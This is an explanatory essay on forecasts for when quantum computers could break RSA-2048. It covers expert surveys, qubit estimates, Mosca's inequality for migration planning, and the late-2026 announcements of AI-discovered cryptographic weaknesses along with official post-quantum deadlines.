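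The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* defines the machine in its survey question more narrowly than many reports suggest, as one "able to break RSA-2048 in 24h". Gidney's design with under a million qubits would not meet that definition if it needed five days.

The ranges are also easy to misread. Each expert chose a band of probabilities. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* explains that the two ends of each published range are averages, one based on an optimistic reading of the answers, in which the machine arrives sooner, and the other on a pessimistic one. So 28% to 49% does not show how far the experts disagreed. Yellow's *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years* put only the upper end in its headline and applied it to Bitcoin, whose elliptic-curve keys would probably be broken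 before RSA-2048. The article gives the full range and adds that half of the experts chose a figure of roughly 50% or higher.

The experts have become more confident in recent years. The ten-year figure was 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023, both apparently on the optimistic reading. The optimistic figure then rose to 34% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. Some of the rise may come from changes in the panel, which shrank from 37 experts in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. The authors also have a stake in the result, since Mosca is the chief executive of evolutionQ and Piani works there. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* describes the company as a leading provider of "quantum-safe" security. But the steep rise in the last edition fits the events of 2024 and 2025, when Google's logical qubit improved as it was made larger and Gidney cut the estimate for breaking RSA-2048.

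In January 2026, prices on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events, implied a roughly 40% chance that a useful quantum computer would exist by 2030. A machine could be useful for chemistry long before it could break RSA-2048, so this figure does not imply that bettors expect a code-breaking machine sooner than the survey's respondents do.

Individual experts have mostly avoided giving probabilities. *Aaronson Warns* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Aaronson warned that quantum hardware specialists now expected a code-breaking machine by around 2029, and he urged people to replace their encryption now. He was passing on the expectations of others, many of whom build the machines, but his long record of criticising hype gives the warning some weight.

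In August 2025, Gidney advised readers on which developments to follow but gave no date. In his May 2025 estimate for RSA-2048, he backed a draft US plan to discourage the use of vulnerable encryption after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. He wrote that he did not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but didn't want security to depend on slow progress.

### How an extrapolation from 2020 has fared

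In 2020, Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated an index that estimates how many logical qubits a machine could support, given its physical qubits and error rate. They called the unit "generalized logical qubits" because the formula also gives values below 1 for machines too noisy to support even one. They set the requirement for RSA-2048 at 4,100, close to the 2 × 2,048 + 3 = 4,099 that Beauregard's circuit would need.

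Their estimate of less than 5% before 2039 is now far below the most pessimistic average in the 2025 expert survey, which is 28% for a period ending about three years earlier.

Part of the difference comes from the smaller target. Gidney's figure of 1,399 logical qubits is about a third of 4,100, so an exponential trend reaches it about one and a half doublings sooner. Hardware has also improved quickly. *Quantum Horizon* (June 2026) puts the best machines at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about a hundred logical ones.

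That doesn't mean the builders have covered a fourteenth of the distance to 1,399, because the logical qubits of 2026 make errors far more often than breaking RSA-2048 would allow. The 2020 index also leaves out how long a machine can keep computing, where the gap is widest. Sevilla and Riedel's approach could therefore overestimate the size of the target and underestimate what it takes to reach it. Their forecast for 2039 may still prove correct, but a figure below 5% now looks overconfident.

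### Why a small chance can be enough

Encryption may need to be replaced before a code-breaking machine exists, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once one is built. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The defence is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently.

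Michele Mosca, the co-author of the survey, reduced the decision to three lengths of time. Let x be the number of years for which your data must stay secret, y the number of years you need to replace your encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break it. You have a problem if

x + y > z

Suppose that in December 2026 a hospital must keep patient records secret for 10 years and needs 5 years to replace its systems. The last records it sends with the old encryption, in December 2031, must stay secret until December 2041, so x + y is 15. If the machine arrives in December 2035, z is 9, and any records an attacker has collected since December 2025 will still be sensitive. The hospital can no longer protect the first year of that traffic, but it can limit how much more an attacker collects.

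Nobody knows z, so a hospital with ordinary needs has to estimate the probability that z is less than 15 years. The experts in the latest survey would put that probability at 51% to 70%, and a sceptic who halves the lower figure still gets about 25%. For a shop that must protect a payment for only a few days, x is almost zero, so the relevant period is 5 years instead of 15. Global Risk Institute's *2023 Quantum Threat Timeline Report* advises organisations to work from their own shelf lives and migration times.

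US officials express different degrees of certainty about whether adversaries are recording encrypted traffic to decrypt later. The executive order on post-quantum cryptography that President Trump signed in June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) mentions the risk that adversaries are collecting data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks and spies abroad, stated in December that they are already doing it. Even so, the first code-breaking machines would limit how much of that traffic could be decrypted. At 3.14 days per key, one machine could break about 116 RSA-2048 keys a year. Its owners would have to choose their targets, so diplomats have more to fear than people who shop online.

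Digital signatures prove who sent a message or wrote a program. Organisations can usually replace them a little later than encryption, because a recorded signature gives an attacker nothing to decrypt and forging a new one requires a working code-breaking machine. The exception is equipment that will stay in use for decades and cannot accept new software.

Whether to prepare now also depends on cost. Most organisations will have to replace RSA eventually, so acting now costs them only the extra expense of doing it early. If, to use invented figures, that expense is 2 million dollars and a breach would cost 100 million, acting early is worthwhile when the chance that it prevents the breach exceeds 2%. Someone who thinks a code-breaking machine is unlikely can therefore still have good reason to prepare for one.

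### The announcements of November and December 2026

The first step of the procedure was especially useful in late 2026, when alarming news about encryption appeared almost daily but none of it was about quantum hardware.

Aaronson rejected rumours that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026). But he thought that leading AI companies might have other, undisclosed results that affected current standards, and he was proved right within days.

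On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, found by one of its AI models. The main post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rely on problems of this type. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote that the algorithm's running time grows only slightly faster than a power of the problem's size, so in his view the problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He added that the algorithm seemed too slow to be practical, even on a machine large enough for Shor's algorithm.

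The other discovery concerned encryption already in use. On 2 December, US agencies announced that several AI companies had privately reported weaknesses to them. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had been testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

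Both discoveries are mathematical attacks. They didn't lower gate error rates or keep logical qubits running longer, so they give no reason to expect a large quantum computer sooner. However, if the secret method is a more efficient quantum attack on a particular type of key, a smaller machine could break that type. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), declined to comment on whether quantum computers were involved.

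The official assessments were calmer than the headlines. NIST (2026) examined the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but urged organisations to adopt them faster. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that this confidence seems to refer only to the published lattice work, not the secret findings. NIST and Aaronson don't necessarily contradict each other, since an algorithm can be fast for enormous keys and still useless against keys of the size people use.

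The NCSC also judged that the lattice research did not threaten post-quantum cryptography (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Whitehouse told journalists that the secret discovery was "new" and "valid" but posed no immediate threat. He expected it to remain a matter for national security, out of the reach of criminals (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

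Outsiders tried to work out which algorithms were affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, looked at which methods the NSA wanted operators to remove and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than expected. He thought RSA might still do as a stopgap. This is a reasonable inference from an expert, but it is not proof. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance does not describe those methods as broken, and that none had been approved for national security systems.

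The third step is harder to apply here, because the people who know the details can't discuss them. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. He told readers not to ignore the news and to assume that anything with RSA or elliptic curves was affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) recounts that he then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines. The briefing gave Prince real knowledge, but his company also sells protection against such attacks.

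AI companies benefit from looking powerful, so their word alone would not settle the matter either. Two things make their statement more credible. Britain's agency vouched for the secret discovery, although its confirmation was not fully independent because it had learned of the discovery from its American partner. The companies also brought forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and disruptive.

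This news matters a great deal for the decision about encryption, even though it doesn't change the forecast for quantum computers, because z in Mosca's inequality is the time until someone can break the encryption by any method. If you put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within five years at 10%, and the chance of a practical mathematical attack in the same period at 5%, the chance of at least one is 14.5%, assuming they are independent.

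The lattice result concerns the replacements for RSA. Anthropic wrote that its work had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered long-term confidence in structured lattices. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) therefore recommends that organisations treat the ability to change algorithms as part of the migration. An organisation that replaces RSA with a lattice method it can't easily change may face the same problem again.

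The public may find future discoveries harder to judge. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had stopped the AI companies' research on cryptography and proposed a "first look" at the findings of any company that resumed it. If that arrangement lasts, a year without published discoveries will be weaker evidence that nobody has made one.

### Official deadlines in December 2026

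| Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and suppliers of US national security systems | Meet the NSA's newer requirements, starting with new equipment | 1 January 2027 |
| US civilian agencies, for their most important systems | Use post-quantum methods to agree on secret keys | 31 December 2030 |
| The same agencies and systems | Use post-quantum signatures | 31 December 2031 |
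| US government contractors | Comply with NIST's standards, under a rule still to come | 31 December 2030 |
| British organisations, for their highest-priority systems | Move to post-quantum cryptography | End of 2030 |

The two dates for US agencies come from Trump's executive order. It makes sense that the deadline for keys comes before the one for signatures, because only encrypted messages are worth recording before a code-breaking machine exists. The White House budget office issued detailed instructions two days after the order, according to the law firm Wiley's *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. Matishak and Martin report that the order also gives agencies until 2035 to finish the whole transition. The order's published text doesn't include that date, but a 2022 presidential memorandum had already set 2035 as a goal.

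In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reported the January deadline for national security systems just as the NSA told the operators of those systems to speed up. Soghoian writes that NIST plans to retire the older standards earlier than scheduled but had not published the new dates by early December.

Britain kept its timetable. Whitehouse said the deadlines "aren't optional", even though code-breaking quantum computers "may never turn up". He estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of Britain's internet traffic. Most private users will get it through automatic updates, so the work falls mainly on organisations with old or specialised systems.

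### False alarms and belief

Some people see no reason to take the next claim seriously after so many false alarms. Recht (2026), a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a version of this case in *Cryptopocalypse*. He argues that 32 years after Shor published his algorithm, RSA is still in use and nobody has factored a number above 15 with a quantum computer. He considers the machines on sale useless and is not frightened by the prospect of a better one.

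His facts are largely right, and the worked example supports part of his conclusion, since a reader who knows the record can almost ignore a company's target date. But the failed promises came mostly from companies and from people who factored specially chosen numbers, so they don't make a replicated experiment on logical qubits much less convincing. The record of 15 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because factoring small numbers would give little warning even if a large machine were close.

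Recht's piece of 1 December had a subtitle dismissing talk of AI companies cracking encryption as irresponsible rumour. Two days later, the NCSC confirmed a valid discovery that affected algorithms in use. The discovery doesn't weaken his doubts about quantum computers, but it shows the danger of rejecting a subject because of its reputation, since the new claim was of a different kind and came from different people.

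Conversely, people who replace their encryption don't necessarily believe that a code-breaking machine is coming soon. Gidney supported a 2030 deadline for discouraging the old methods without expecting the machine by then. The hospital in the example has reason to act at a probability of 25%, even though the danger probably won't materialise.

Caution is no reason to rush, though. Soghoian fears that panic will lead organisations to change critical systems without the years of planning and testing they had before the year 2000, and that some of those systems will fail. An organisation that starts early can avoid much of this risk because it has time to list where it uses RSA and elliptic curves, protect the data that must stay secret longest, and test each replacement before depending on it.
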